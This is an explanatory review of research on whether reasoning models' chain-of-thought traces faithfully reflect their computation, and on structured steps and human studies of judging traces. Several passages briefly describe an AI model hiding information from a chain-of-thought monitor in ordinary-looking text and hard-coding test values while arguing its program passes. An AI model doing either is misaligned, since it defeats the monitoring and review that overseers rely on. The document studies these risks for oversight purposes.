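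Boppana and colleagues also measured how often R1 backtracks or has a sudden realization. Such moments made up 2.0% of steps in its traces when the probe was confident throughout, and 4.5% in the others. This is a weaker link than their statement that these moments occur "almost exclusively" where the model's internal confidence shifts. A "wait" in the text is thus only weak evidence of real uncertainty.

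Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step, they checked whether the model's activations gave the right answer a probability above 30%, and whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps. The researchers sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. The most common type, 58.0% of detections, was a step the model wrote while its internal signal for the answer was barely changing.

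Some of this mismatch is harmless. A teacher who writes out a proof knows the result from the start but states it last, and this measure would count every line in between as a mismatch. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the text of the mismatched steps mattered. Replacing it changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing other steps reduced accuracy more. Much of the late text was apparently unnecessary for the answer.

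### Right answers with invalid traces

A trace can also reach the right answer through invalid reasoning. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, studied this with artificial word problems in which a program can check every step. In one problem, the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of salivary glands in a manatee are both 21. Calculating a manatee's organs requires the second number, so a trace that uses the first is invalid even though it gets the same total.

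The researchers trained small models only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones. The share of correct answers with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations contained no error in arithmetic or form, so a reader would have to compare them with the problem to find what was wrong.

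Models trained on traces from unrelated problems answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly, compared with 88% for a model trained without traces. On problems of 23 operations, the model trained on valid traces scored 58%, compared with about 18% for the model without traces, so the intermediate text helped. But it didn't have to be fully readable. A model trained on traces with roughly the first fifth scrambled still scored 60%, although none of the traces it produced were valid.

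These models had 124 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial model has, and Puduppully and colleagues state that they did not measure faithfulness. Their experiments show that a text can help a model reach the right answer without being a correct argument for it.

### The case against reading traces as explanations

Barez and colleagues argued in 2025 that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's behaviour. They say a faithful explanation must be sound, affect the conclusion and include all the relevant causes. Chains of thought can fail each requirement. The reasoning can be unsound, as when a model calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without comment. The deleted-step experiments show that some steps don't affect the conclusion, and the hint experiments show that a chain can leave out a relevant cause.

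They suggest the cause is that a network computes many things in parallel, often by several redundant routes, while a text can present only one line of argument. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by looking up roughly what such numbers sum to, but when asked how it did so, it describes carrying digits. The model gives that description after answering, so it is weak evidence of what the model would have written while working.

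Barez and colleagues would keep chains of thought, which they consider useful for communication, but they object to treating them as sufficient evidence of how a model reached its answer. In their sample of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought, 244 presented it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues point out in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2026) that training typically rewards a reasoning model for a correct final answer, whatever the trace contains. In their experiments, they trained models to write out the record of a search algorithm before giving the path through a maze. The validity of the record was only loosely related to the correctness of the path. A model trained on mazes often produced an extremely long record even on an open field with no walls.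 The researchers conclude that any resemblance between a trace and human reasoning may be accidental, and that people should verify the solution rather than rely on the trace.

They also dismiss the "aha" in a trace, because they think a model has no internal state that could suddenly change. Boppana and colleagues' probe provides evidence against this. On a question about Python, R1 first favoured an answer based on Python 2, and the probe's prediction changed at about the point where the difference from Python 3 appeared in the trace. The maze evidence also comes from specially trained models. Kambhampati co-wrote both the word-problem study and Bhambri and colleagues' work on incorrect traces, so these results are not fully independent.

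### Some of the work must pass through the text

The main reply to these criticisms is that a model has to write some results down before it can build on them. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed number of layers. Results can move to later layers and later tokens but not back to an earlier layer, so to use a result from a late layer as the starting point for more work, the model has to write a token and read it back in.

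This limits calculations in which each step needs the result of the previous one. A network can add eight numbers in three rounds by adding pairs at the same time. But in the Euclidean algorithm, each division uses the remainder from the last. If a calculation of this kind is long enough, some of it must pass through the text.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantify the argument using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, that a model can perform between one readable point and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the depth is at most 11,662 at the maximum text length, and doubling the length of the text adds only 20. If a model instead fed its activations back into itself in place of words, the depth would grow with every such step.

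These figures are upper limits, and a model may do much less internally. What a person would call one reasoning step also takes many elementary operations. The argument therefore gives no guarantee about short problems such as the hall calculation, which may fit within a single pass. This agrees with Boppana and colleagues' finding that R1 often had the answers to recall questions at once but worked through harder ones in the text.

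Li and colleagues found evidence for the opposite. In their data, chain of thought improved accuracy most where the text and the internal signal were least aligned, with a correlation of −0.42. But that result came largely from one set of planning problems, and a rank correlation was not statistically significant. A text can also be essential to a calculation without showing when the model settled on the answer.

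Emmons, Jenner and colleagues tested the argument in 2025 with tasks that models could do well only by using a chain of thought. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the models struggled to perform well while hiding what they were doing from a monitor. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, likewise treats the trace as a scratchpad in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). Its experiments suggest that the trace might contain enough information for monitoring.

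Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that written tokens capture only part of the state of a computation, and that training could in principle teach a model to hide information in ordinary-looking text. The text is informative when the model needs it to work out the answer, but it can still omit something that influenced the answer, such as the professor.

### The same doubts apply to structured steps

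A labeled step can still be unfaithful. Suppose the professor's remark leads a model to choose option C. The model could then write that its goal is to find the option that fits a passage, that the option must not contradict the second paragraph, and that C meets this condition. A reader can check whether C contradicts the paragraph but can't tell whether the condition played any part in the choice.

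Researchers could test an intent-and-constraint step in the same ways as any other text. In the hall problem, they could change the stated number of broken seats from 35 to 40 and let the model continue. If the answer fell from 325 to 320, the condition had an effect. If it stayed at 325, the model might have ignored the condition, or it might have sensibly used the number in the question instead.

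An orderly plan can also be a habit learned in training. Puduppully and colleagues' model normally calculated only the quantities it needed, which looks like planning. When the researchers kept the problem but asked for a different quantity, the model sometimes included extra calculations, and 89% to 97% of these were for the original question.

Structure can help when the answer has to depend on the steps. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found in 2023 that dividing a question into subquestions made models' reasoning more faithful. Lyu and colleagues had a model translate a question into a program that a computer then ran, so the answer came from the program. This method works only for questions that can be translated into programs, and it doesn't explain why the model wrote that program.

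When a second model rewrites a finished trace into steps, it may misrepresent the trace, which may itself misrepresent the first model's computation. For example, the second model could change the hall trace's "360 − 35 = 335" to the correct result, 325. The reader would then not learn that the first model had made a mistake.

### Checking an argument that isn't the model's own

A person can still check an argument without knowing where it came from. For example, the conditions on the greatest common divisor prove that 21 is right even if the model guessed it. Barez and colleagues acknowledge a similar view in medicine, that a doctor could use a model's textbook justification to verify a diagnosis even if the model copied the diagnosis from similar cases. The doctor must be able to check the premises, though, and consider whether the same facts would fit another disease.

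A successful check supports that one answer, but it doesn't show that the model will get the next case right. A model that copied the diagnosis from a similar case may fail when no similar case exists. Checking is also less useful when several answers are defensible. A model choosing between two qualified job applicants may be able to write a sound argument for either. Checking its argument for the first won't show whether it would have chosen the second if the names had been swapped.

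Safety reviewers face the same difficulty. A model that has hard-coded the values in a test can correctly argue that its program passes. A reviewer who checks only that argument will miss the hard-coding.

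## What would structured steps of intent and constraint look like instead?

A person can check an argument without knowing whether it produced the model's answer, but free-form text makes the checking slow. An intent-and-constraint step has five parts: the intent, the constraints, the inputs, the result, and a check of the result against the constraints. The inputs are the facts and earlier results the step uses, each listed with its source.

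### One plan in both forms

Suppose someone asks a model to plan a two-day meeting for twelve people on a budget of $3,000. The venue must be step-free so that a wheelchair user can reach the room. The available room costs $850 a day, and lunch costs $45 per person per day. The organiser would also like to hire presentation equipment for $700 if the budget allows. A free-form trace, again invented, might read like this.

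> The room is 850 a day, two days, so 1,700. Lunch is 45 each, 12 × 45 = 540. That's 2,240 so far. Wait, did I count both days for the room? 850 × 2 = 1,700, yes. So 3,000 − 2,240 = 760 left, and the equipment is 700. That fits. 1,700 + 540 + 700 = 2,940, under 3,000. OK, include the equipment.

All the arithmetic is right, so a reader who repeats it finds nothing wrong. But the trace includes lunch for only one day. Lunch for two days costs $1,080, which brings the total to $3,480. That is $480 over budget, so the organiser should do without the equipment. The recheck covers both days, but only for the room.

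Here are the last two steps of the same reasoning in structured form.

| Part | Step 2: lunch | Step 3: equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Find the cost of lunch for the whole meeting | Decide whether to hire the equipment |
| Constraints | Covers all twelve people; covers both days | Total cost is at most $3,000 |
| Inputs | 12 people and $45 a head a day, from the request | Room $1,700, from step 1; lunch $540, from step 2; equipment $700, from the request |
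| Result | $540 | Hire it, for a total of $2,940 |
| Check | 12 × 45 = 540 | 2,940 is below 3,000 |

In step 2, the constraints mention both days, but the number of days appears in neither the inputs nor the calculation. A reader can notice this without looking at any other step. The model's own check misses the error because it only repeats the multiplication. A better check would divide $540 by twelve people and two days, which gives $22.50 per person per day, half the stated price.

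Step 3 correctly passes its check given its inputs, and someone who read only that step would approve the equipment. But the inputs show that the $540 came from step 2, so a reader who finds the mistake there knows that step 3 needs redoing too.

A reader can see the mistake only because the model wrote "covers both days". A model that leaves out the second day when it multiplies may also leave it out when it lists the constraints, and then step 2 would look fine.

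Suppose step 1 leaves out step-free access and lists only two constraints, that the room seats twelve and that it is free on both days. The chosen room is up a flight of stairs in a building without a lift, but step 1 still passes. Once someone corrects the lunch and drops the equipment, every other step passes too. The plan now costs $2,780, and anyone who can't climb stairs can't get to the room. Checking each step against its own constraints won't reveal this, so the reader has to go back to the request and look for conditions missing from the list.

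*Audit-of-Understanding* (2025) describes a method that might help. Before solving a problem, the model lists the facts and subgoals a solution requires and labels each one as given, inferred or missing. A validator then rejects those that lack support. In the meeting example, the model would label "the room is step-free" as missing, because nobody has told it whether the room is. But the prompt asks for a minimal list of essential items, and a model that treats the request as a budgeting problem might leave step-free access off the list.

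### From stated intents to testable constraints

Published designs use some of these five parts. In *SWI*, Yin, Hwang and Carenini (2025) introduced Speaking with Intent, an instruction that requires a model to state its intent between two tags before each sentence. The intent must explain the sentence that follows. With this instruction, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters answered 55.1% of mathematics problems correctly on average, compared with 51.7% without it and 53.0% when asked to think step by step.

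The intents are free text with no constraints, which limits their use for checking. In one example, the model summarised a news story about a dog that balances a tennis ball. Its stated intent was to mention the dog's other interests to give a fuller picture of its personality, and it then wrote that the dog enjoys swimming. The intent is easy to follow, but almost any sentence about the dog would have met it. A constraint such as "covers both days" is more useful to a reader because a result can fail to meet it.

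Yin and colleagues also asked people to rate the intents in twelve outputs from each of six datasets. Three people scored each output from 1 (bad) to 3 (good) on whether the analysis matched the stated intents (coherence), whether the intents helped solve the problem (effectiveness), and whether they made the reasoning easier to understand (interpretability).

| Task (dataset) | Coherence | Effectiveness | Interpretability |
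|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 2.90 | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH500) | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.83 |
| Multiple-choice reasoning (BBH) | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.33 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 2.67 | 2.53 | 2.37 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 2.83 | 2.77 | 2.83 |
| One-line news summaries (XSum) | 2.70 | 2.60 | 2.57 |

The scores are high, particularly for mathematics, but they are weak evidence that intents help. The raters did not have to find any errors, and they saw only outputs with intents, so they had to imagine what the reasoning would have been like without them.

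The researchers also planted decoy outputs with the intents reversed. About 60% of the raters still gave the decoy a good score for coherence. The researchers suggest that these raters may not have been paying full attention. They rejected only the 10% or so of submissions that both failed the decoy and took an unreasonably short time, so the scores still include many raters who failed it. Inattention may well explain the whole result, but raters would also give these scores if they glanced at a labelled purpose and assumed that the next sentence served it.

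Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints-of-Thought*, came closest to the full proposal. Each reasoning step in their method pairs an intent in ordinary language with a constraint that a computer can test. They tried it on several tasks, including the board game Risk, in which players place troops on territories. A player describes a strategy, and a language model turns it into a list of pairs. For example, the intent might be to reinforce a border to deter an enemy, and the constraint to place 5 troops on Territory A. A planning program then searches for good moves and discards those that violate the constraint before exploring them.

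The program enforces the constraints, so they directly shape the plan. This makes them more likely to be faithful than constraints that a model only writes down. Enforcement doesn't make the intents more faithful, because a model could state the wrong purpose for a constraint and the program would still enforce the constraint.

Eighteen people with an average age of about 22 played Risk with the system in three modes, in which it followed the player's stated strategy, ignored it and tried to win, or worked against it. Players rated alignment with their strategy, transparency, usability and trust on seven-point scales, and the mode that followed their strategy scored significantly higher on all four. Alrashedy and colleagues conclude that the pairs improve transparency and trust. But no player saw a free-form chain of thought, and people presumably prefer a system that does what they ask,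 whatever it displays. The ratings also didn't differ significantly between the mode that ignored the player's strategy and the mode that worked against it, which is surprising if players could easily see the system's reasoning.

The Risk data also show that constraint lists can be incomplete. Compared with the territories that human players had chosen, the extracted constraints had a recall of 0.81, so they missed about a fifth of them. Some constraints were too narrow, since turning a loose wish into a testable condition can make it more precise than the person meant. One player wrote that the yellow continent was a "get away" from which to reach any country, and spread 14 troops over five territories on three other continents as well as yellow. The system put all 14 on a single yellow territory.

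### Sections for understanding, facts and plan

In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models to write their reasoning in six labelled sections. The model restates the problem, lists the facts and constraints it will use, writes a numbered plan, works through the problem, gives its answer, and assesses its own work with a confidence score from 0 to 10. The training rewarded correct answers, complete sections in the right order, references to earlier sections, and confidence scores that matched whether the answer was right.

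For the meeting, the facts section would list two days and step-free access once, near the top. A reader could compare that list with the request in a few seconds. But the reader would then have to remember "two days" until the lunch calculation, which might come pages later, because the section where the model works through the problem is still free-form. The labelled sections help readers find their way through this long text but don't replace it. In a version built on a Llama model, the reasoning averaged about 22,000 tokens on problems from a difficult mathematics competition.

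The main evidence that ReFIne's output is easier to read comes from QwQ-32B, a model from the same family as those that wrote the traces. It compared the output of ReFIne models with that of similar models trained on plain reasoning. For the smallest model, it rated ReFIne's text easier to follow in 72% of cases. Sun and colleagues later repeated the comparison for the largest model with Claude Opus and with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

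| Judge | ReFIne easier to follow | Equal | Plain easier to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 26.3% | 52.0% | 21.7% |
| People | 52.4% | 0.9% | 46.7% |

The human figures come from three judgements on each of 80 problems, so chance could easily produce a gap of under six points. People chose "clearly better" more often for ReFIne (26.4%) than for plain reasoning (10.1%), but on one of the four sets of problems, 56% of judgements favoured the plain text. Relying on QwQ-32B alone would have led a researcher to expect a much larger benefit for people. The judges were also told to ignore whether the mathematics was right, so the results concern ease of reading and not error detection.

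A labelled facts section may also reveal influences on an answer that a free-form trace would leave out. When a hint from a professor turned a wrong answer into a right one, the largest ReFIne model acknowledged the hint in 86% to 97% of cases, depending on the problems, compared with 66% to 89% for the plain model. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the facts section, which encourages the model to list everything it has been given.

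A further experiment tested whether the answer depends on the early sections. The researchers took problems that the model had solved, multiplied the numbers in its understanding, facts and plan sections by factors between two and five, and had it continue. The smallest model lost up to half of its correct answers, but the largest lost only 4% to 19%. When the researchers inspected the outputs, larger models often appeared to have corrected the altered numbers to match the original question. This helps accuracy, but it also means that an error in the list of facts may not lead to a wrong answer.

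### Claims paired with evidence

Another approach is to pair each claim with the evidence for it. A 2025 competition asked systems to list every condition in a logic problem, split a finished chain of thought into such pairs, and judge whether each piece of evidence proves its claim. *LLMSR@XLLM25* (Li, Wan and Sui, 2025) describes an entry that used a small Llama 3 model without further training and came fifth. Entries were graded by F1 score, which falls when a system misses items or adds wrong ones. On the second test set, the model scored 75 out of 100 for listing conditions, 47 for identifying claims, 20 for matching claims with evidence, and 12 on the measure that covered its verdicts on the pairs. It invented evidence, repeated conditions in place of evidence and mishandled negation. Newer models would probably do much better, but this one was better at listing what a problem says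 than at judging whether a step follows from it.

The lunch slip shows why a claim may need an intent as well as evidence. Suppose the claim is "lunch costs $540" and the evidence is the price per head and the number of people. This evidence proves the cost for one day. A reader can tell that the claim is the wrong one only by knowing the intent, which is to find the cost for the whole meeting.

Evidence can also come from outside the model's text. *Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) presents a tool that retrieves evidence for each claim and marks it as supporting, neutral or contradictory. In a study of 13 people, participants produced better rationales for their decisions with the tool than with ChatGPT 5 Pro. For the meeting, the tool might find a page that mentions the stairs, but only if it was checking a claim about access.

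### The result first, then the justification

Lawyers and military officers often state a conclusion and then defend it. *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts this convention into a four-part prompt. The model commits to an answer, grounds it in specific facts, defends it with evidence and restates it. On yes-or-no questions from law, medicine and finance, four models averaged 83.9% accuracy with this prompt, compared with 78.6% when they thought step by step and 80.9% when they answered without explanation.

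Programs scored the justifications by searching for patterns, such as an answer in the first or last 200 characters or phrases like "according to", and no person rated them. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a response can score well and still contain factual errors. They found that higher scores went with correct answers, but their grading method may explain some of this. When they removed the instructions about stating the answer clearly, accuracy on one set of yes-or-no questions fell to 35%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The grading program may have failed to find the answer in many responses.

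The model writes its answer first, so its justification is post-hoc by design. For the meeting, the response would open by recommending the equipment, then support this with the $2,940 total and the $3,000 limit. The reader learns at once what is at stake, but sees the wrong conclusion before any of the figures.

Qian and colleagues write that the format makes it easier for reviewers to find errors when the answer is wrong, but they also warn that structured justifications may make wrong answers more convincing. The two predictions could hold for different readers, but their study tested neither.

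### Plans that coding agents submit for approval

Coding agents, models that write and edit software with some independence, can propose a plan and wait for a person to approve it before changing anything. *Structured-Prompt-Driven Development (SPDD)*, an article on software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes a detailed version of this practice. A single document sets out the requirements, the main entities and how they relate, the approach, and where the change fits into the existing system. It also lists concrete, testable steps, general engineering norms, and safeguards the code must never violate, such as security rules. Reviewers work from that document rather than from scattered chat logs and partial code changes.

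The requirements correspond to intents and the safeguards to constraints. But a plan describes work the agent hasn't done yet, whereas a reasoning trace accompanies an answer the model is about to give. This makes it easier to check the agent's work against a plan. If the plan includes a rule that passwords never appear in a log file, a reviewer can later test whether the program follows it. A person who is asked to approve a plan can also stop a mistake before it does any harm. The Risk system has a similar step, in which the player accepts the proposed troop placement or asks for changes.

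Approval covers only what the plan contains. For the meeting, an agent might propose to book the room, order lunch for twelve and hire the equipment if the money allows. The organiser could reasonably approve this, and the agent would make the lunch mistake afterwards, when it did the sums. Automatic checks on a plan can also be narrower than they sound. *What if AI agents weren't black boxes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that agents submit structured next steps for inspection, in some cases with human approval. The system would check that it can carry out a step, but not that the step is correct or is what the user intended.

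### Reasoning in steps, or converting a trace afterwards

Developers can have the model reason in structured steps from the start. *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that names each step and marks its inputs and outputs. Automatic audits of those steps revealed likely errors on tasks such as extracting values from a clinical note and putting them into a formula. *Structured Reasoning for LLMs* presents a related design with a fixed set of step labels and a graph that links the steps.

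Reasoning in steps makes it possible to stop an error before the model builds on it. In *LogicTrack* (2026), the model writes one step at a time, with its context, an explanation and a conclusion. Another model translates the step into formal logic, and a program called a solver checks whether the conclusion follows by testing whether the premises could all be true while the conclusion is false. For example, if the premises were twelve people, $45 per person per day and two days, the solver would reject a total of $540 before the model moved on to the equipment. But if the translation left out the two days, the solver wouldn't catch the error.

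The other method is to let the model reason freely and convert the trace into structured steps afterwards. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) converts each trace into steps that compute something, state an assumption, make a deduction or draw the final conclusion. Each step lists the earlier results it depends on. A program recalculates the computations, and a language model judges the parts a program can't check. The method also separates constraints that must hold throughout, such as a robot never entering a forbidden square, from those that apply only at the end, such as the robot reaching its goal. The step-free rule and the budget limit would need the same distinction if the plan had several venues.

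Zhong and colleagues point out that a model converting a faulty trace may drop the constraint that the trace violates, because the result then looks consistent. For example, someone converting the meeting trace could write "lunch for twelve people" as the constraint, since that is what the trace calculated. To prevent this, one model lists the facts and constraints from the request without seeing the trace, and another then uses that list to convert the trace.

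They compared this with conversion in a single pass, measuring how often the model got the right answer after feedback from the checks. Success on robot planning problems rose from 88.4% to 94.7%. On 30 competition mathematics problems it rose from 86.7% to 90.0%, a difference of one problem. On questions about family relationships it fell slightly, from 70.7% to 69.3%, perhaps because those stories contain few explicit constraints to extract. The separation seems to help when a request has firm conditions, as the meeting does. But a model that reads only the request can still overlook step-free access, so the list may be incomplete.

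Conversion doesn't change the original reasoning, while a required format may make the model less accurate. Conversion can also omit dead ends that readers don't need, but it can hide mistakes, as when the second model in the earlier example corrects the 335 in the hall trace.

For the commercial models most people use, the two methods are less distinct than they appear. A customer can ask Claude or GPT for structured steps, but a reasoning model usually writes a hidden trace before its visible response. The steps may then be closer to a cleaned-up account of finished reasoning than to the reasoning itself. Only the provider could convert the raw trace into structured steps, and outsiders could not compare the result with the original.

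### What structure makes easier, and what it can conceal

The best argument for intent-and-constraint steps is that they let a person check one part at a time. Someone who knows catering prices could check the lunch step and leave the rest to a colleague. A reader can also compare the list of constraints with the request, which is difficult when the conditions are scattered through a long trace. Each input has a stated source, so a reader doesn't have to remember which earlier figure a number refers to, as they must with the two different 360s in the hall trace.

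Sound steps can still end in a wrong conclusion. A model could calculate a total of $3,480 correctly, note that the limit is $3,000, and still recommend buying the equipment. Zhong and colleagues therefore include a separate check that the conclusion follows from the steps.

The time saved also depends on the size of the steps. The long traces described earlier each contained about 90 checkable claims. If each claim became a step with five parts, the reader would have about 450 entries to read. Larger steps would reduce that number, but each would contain several calculations, and a reader could miss an error in a step whose stated result looks plausible.

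The most serious objection to structured steps is that they can hide omissions. A numbered list of constraints with a tick beside each one looks complete, so the reader may not ask what is missing. Nobody expects a rambling trace to mention every condition, so a careful reader may keep the original request at hand. In the meeting example, the organiser would see, correctly, that the room seats twelve, is free on both days and fits the budget, but nothing on the list would prompt them to ask about stairs.

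Much reasoning is also exploratory. When a model tries factoring 1071 to see whether it helps, it doesn't yet have a condition that the result must satisfy. If the format requires an intent and constraints anyway, the model may make some up, or leave out an attempt that a safety reviewer would want to see. ReFIne avoids this problem by keeping a free-form section, but that also keeps the long text. Some conditions are also hard to test as pass or fail. For example, an organiser who wants the room to feel welcoming can't easily say what would count as a failure.

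Finally, people may trust a tidy page more than they should. The ratings of reversed intents are consistent with this, but carelessness could also explain them. Experimenters have tested plans and subproblems with people, but none of the studies of intents and constraints described here asked people to find a mistake. A direct test would give one group the free-form meeting trace and another the structured steps, with the lunch slip in some versions and the missing access condition in others. Structure might well help people find the lunch slip but make them less likely to notice the missing condition.

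## Do people judge answers better when they see the reasoning trace or a summary of it?

Two experiments from May 2026 compared people who saw a model's reasoning trace or a summary of it with people who saw only its answer. In one, people judged whether a model had answered hard exam questions correctly. In the other, they solved logic problems with a model's help. Summaries made little or no difference to performance in either. Raw traces seemed to help in the exam study and to hurt in the logic study, but neither result is solid.

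### Judging answers to exam questions

In the exam study, by Palod and colleagues, high school graduates each judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers, half of them wrong. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of 25. The first group saw only the question and the answer. The second also read R1's raw trace, and the third read a GPT-4o-mini summary of the trace in under 250 words. The fourth read DeepSeek V3's one-sided post-hoc explanation of why the answer was correct. The fifth read a two-sided explanation from V3, with reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

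One of the questions requires evaluating an integral. In its trace, R1 derives a symmetry shortcut, derives it again to check that it is always valid, and then works through the integration. The summary gives the shortcut without the derivation and replaces the integration steps with "After performing the necessary calculations". A reader of the summary can see which method R1 used but cannot check whether R1 carried it out correctly.

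| What participants saw | Judgements that were correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Raw trace | 60.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| One-sided explanation | 58.3% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

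The last column shows how well people told right answers from wrong ones, as the gap between the two rates did in the earlier example of readers A and B. The accuracy figures for the answer alone and for summaries are slightly inconsistent with the acceptance rates. The paper's appendix gives 53.1% and 57.5%, which are consistent with them.

All five groups did poorly. Even the best two were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Participants were expected to spend about 20 minutes on the whole study, or at most two and a half minutes per question, so few could have checked a long trace line by line.

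### Did only the two-sided explanation help?

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They call raw traces persuasive but not informative, because the traces make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is correct.

The researchers' own figures don't support this. Compared with the answer alone, the raw trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. Readers of the trace separated right from wrong answers as well as readers of the two-sided explanation, both by about 21 points. Summaries led people to accept more right answers, by 5.6 points, and to reject more wrong ones, by 3.2 points, although the researchers write that only the two-sided explanation did both.

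People who read the two-sided explanation accepted wrong answers about 7 points less often than people who read the trace, but they also accepted right answers about 7 points less often. They were more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Whether traces or two-sided explanations work better depends on how often the model is right, as with readers A and B. If acceptance rates stayed the same with a model that is right 90% of the time, readers of traces would judge 72% of answers correctly and readers of two-sided explanations 66%. With a model that is right only 20% of the time, trace readers would judge 52% correctly and explanation readers 56%. Someone who accepted every answer from the more accurate model would be right 90% of the time, so reading either text would be worthwhile with that model only if accepting a wrong answer did far more harm than rejecting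 a right one.

All of these differences are small for an experiment of this size. Each condition produced about 200 judgements. If 60% of 200 independent judgements are correct, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 7 points. The margin on the difference between two conditions is about 10 points, and no two conditions in the table differ by more than 7 in accuracy. Acceptance rates are less certain because each comes from only about 100 judgements. In the last column, the trace and the two-sided explanation are each 15 points above the answer alone, but the margin on a difference between two conditions is about 19 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point difference in accuracy, an experiment would need nearly 800 judgements per condition, or about 100 people instead of 25.

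The appendix also reports a regression that allows for differences between people and between questions. The odds of a correct judgement were 28% lower with the answer alone than with the two-sided explanation (p = 0.032). The odds were about the same with the raw trace as with the two-sided explanation (odds ratio 1.01), so if one of them beats the answer alone, the other presumably does too. The regression's margins of error are narrower than the number of judgements would suggest, and it is unclear why, since allowing for several judgements by the same person usually widens them. A simpler comparison in the same appendix puts the two-sided explanation's advantage over the answer alone between −2.6 and 17.0 points.

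Overreliance was highest with one-sided explanations. People who read them accepted 58.0% of wrong answers, compared with 46.9% for the two-sided version. This difference is significant in the regression (p = 0.017), although the simple margin of error is again large enough to allow for no difference. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result from comparing explanations that argued more or less persuasively for an AI system's prediction. Persuasive explanations did not meaningfully improve accuracy, and they increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. People also took longer to decide.

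### Where two-sided explanations come from

The idea of showing both sides predates reasoning models. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people, 16 in each of five conditions, to decide whether claims based on Wikipedia were true. The claims came from a dataset whose writers had tried to fool the people checking them. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true.

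People judged 59% of the claims correctly without help and 74% with an explanation from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT's own verdicts were right 78% of the time, so people would have done slightly better by always agreeing with it. When the explanation was right, people were right 87% of the time. On claims where the explanation was wrong, people were right only 35% of the time with it, compared with 49% without help. Some participants said they found the explanation convincing because it quoted Wikipedia, even where the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

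In the two-sided condition, ChatGPT wrote one paragraph arguing that the claim was true and another arguing that it was false, and gave no verdict. This reduced overreliance on wrong explanations, but it didn't make people significantly more accurate than a group who read ten relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. The Wikipedia group got 73% right but took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for people who read the one-sided explanation.

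Seeing a second side probably helps more when the weaker case looks weak. Part of one true claim was that Neptune has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued that this was contradicted by Neptune having 14 known moons. A reader who knows nothing about Neptune can see that this makes no sense and side with the paragraph supporting the claim.

The two-sided explanation of the integral gives readers much less help in judging the answer. R1's answer was right, so V3 had no real error to report and instead warned that the symmetry property "might be misapplied" and that a wrong sign in one step would lead to option B. A model can write such warnings about any calculation, so they don't show a student who can't do the integral whether R1 made a mistake. This may be why the two-sided explanation reduced acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same amount relative to the trace.

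Sources give a reader something independent of the model to check an answer against. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, right or wrong, while sources reduced reliance on the wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Raw traces may therefore have an advantage over summaries, which may omit contradictions that would have alerted the reader.

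### Who benefits, and what people find helpful

Before seeing R1's answer, participants in the exam study said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table shows the share of correct judgements in each case.

| What participants saw | Knew the solution | Might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
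| Raw trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

Raw traces and two-sided explanations did best among people who were unsure of the solution and worst among people who thought they knew it. This may be because reading arguments can lead people to abandon a correct answer, which is little risk for those with no answer in mind. Those who said they knew the solution also had to write down their own answer first, which gave them something to compare with R1's.

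Palod and colleagues infer that two-sided explanations help most when people aren't confident that they can solve the problem. The middle column fits this, but in the right-hand column the raw trace does slightly better. Neither difference means much, because the groups are small. The paper doesn't give their sizes, but 61.5% and 76.9% are 8 and 10 out of 13, so two of the figures in the left-hand column may come from as few as 13 judgements each.

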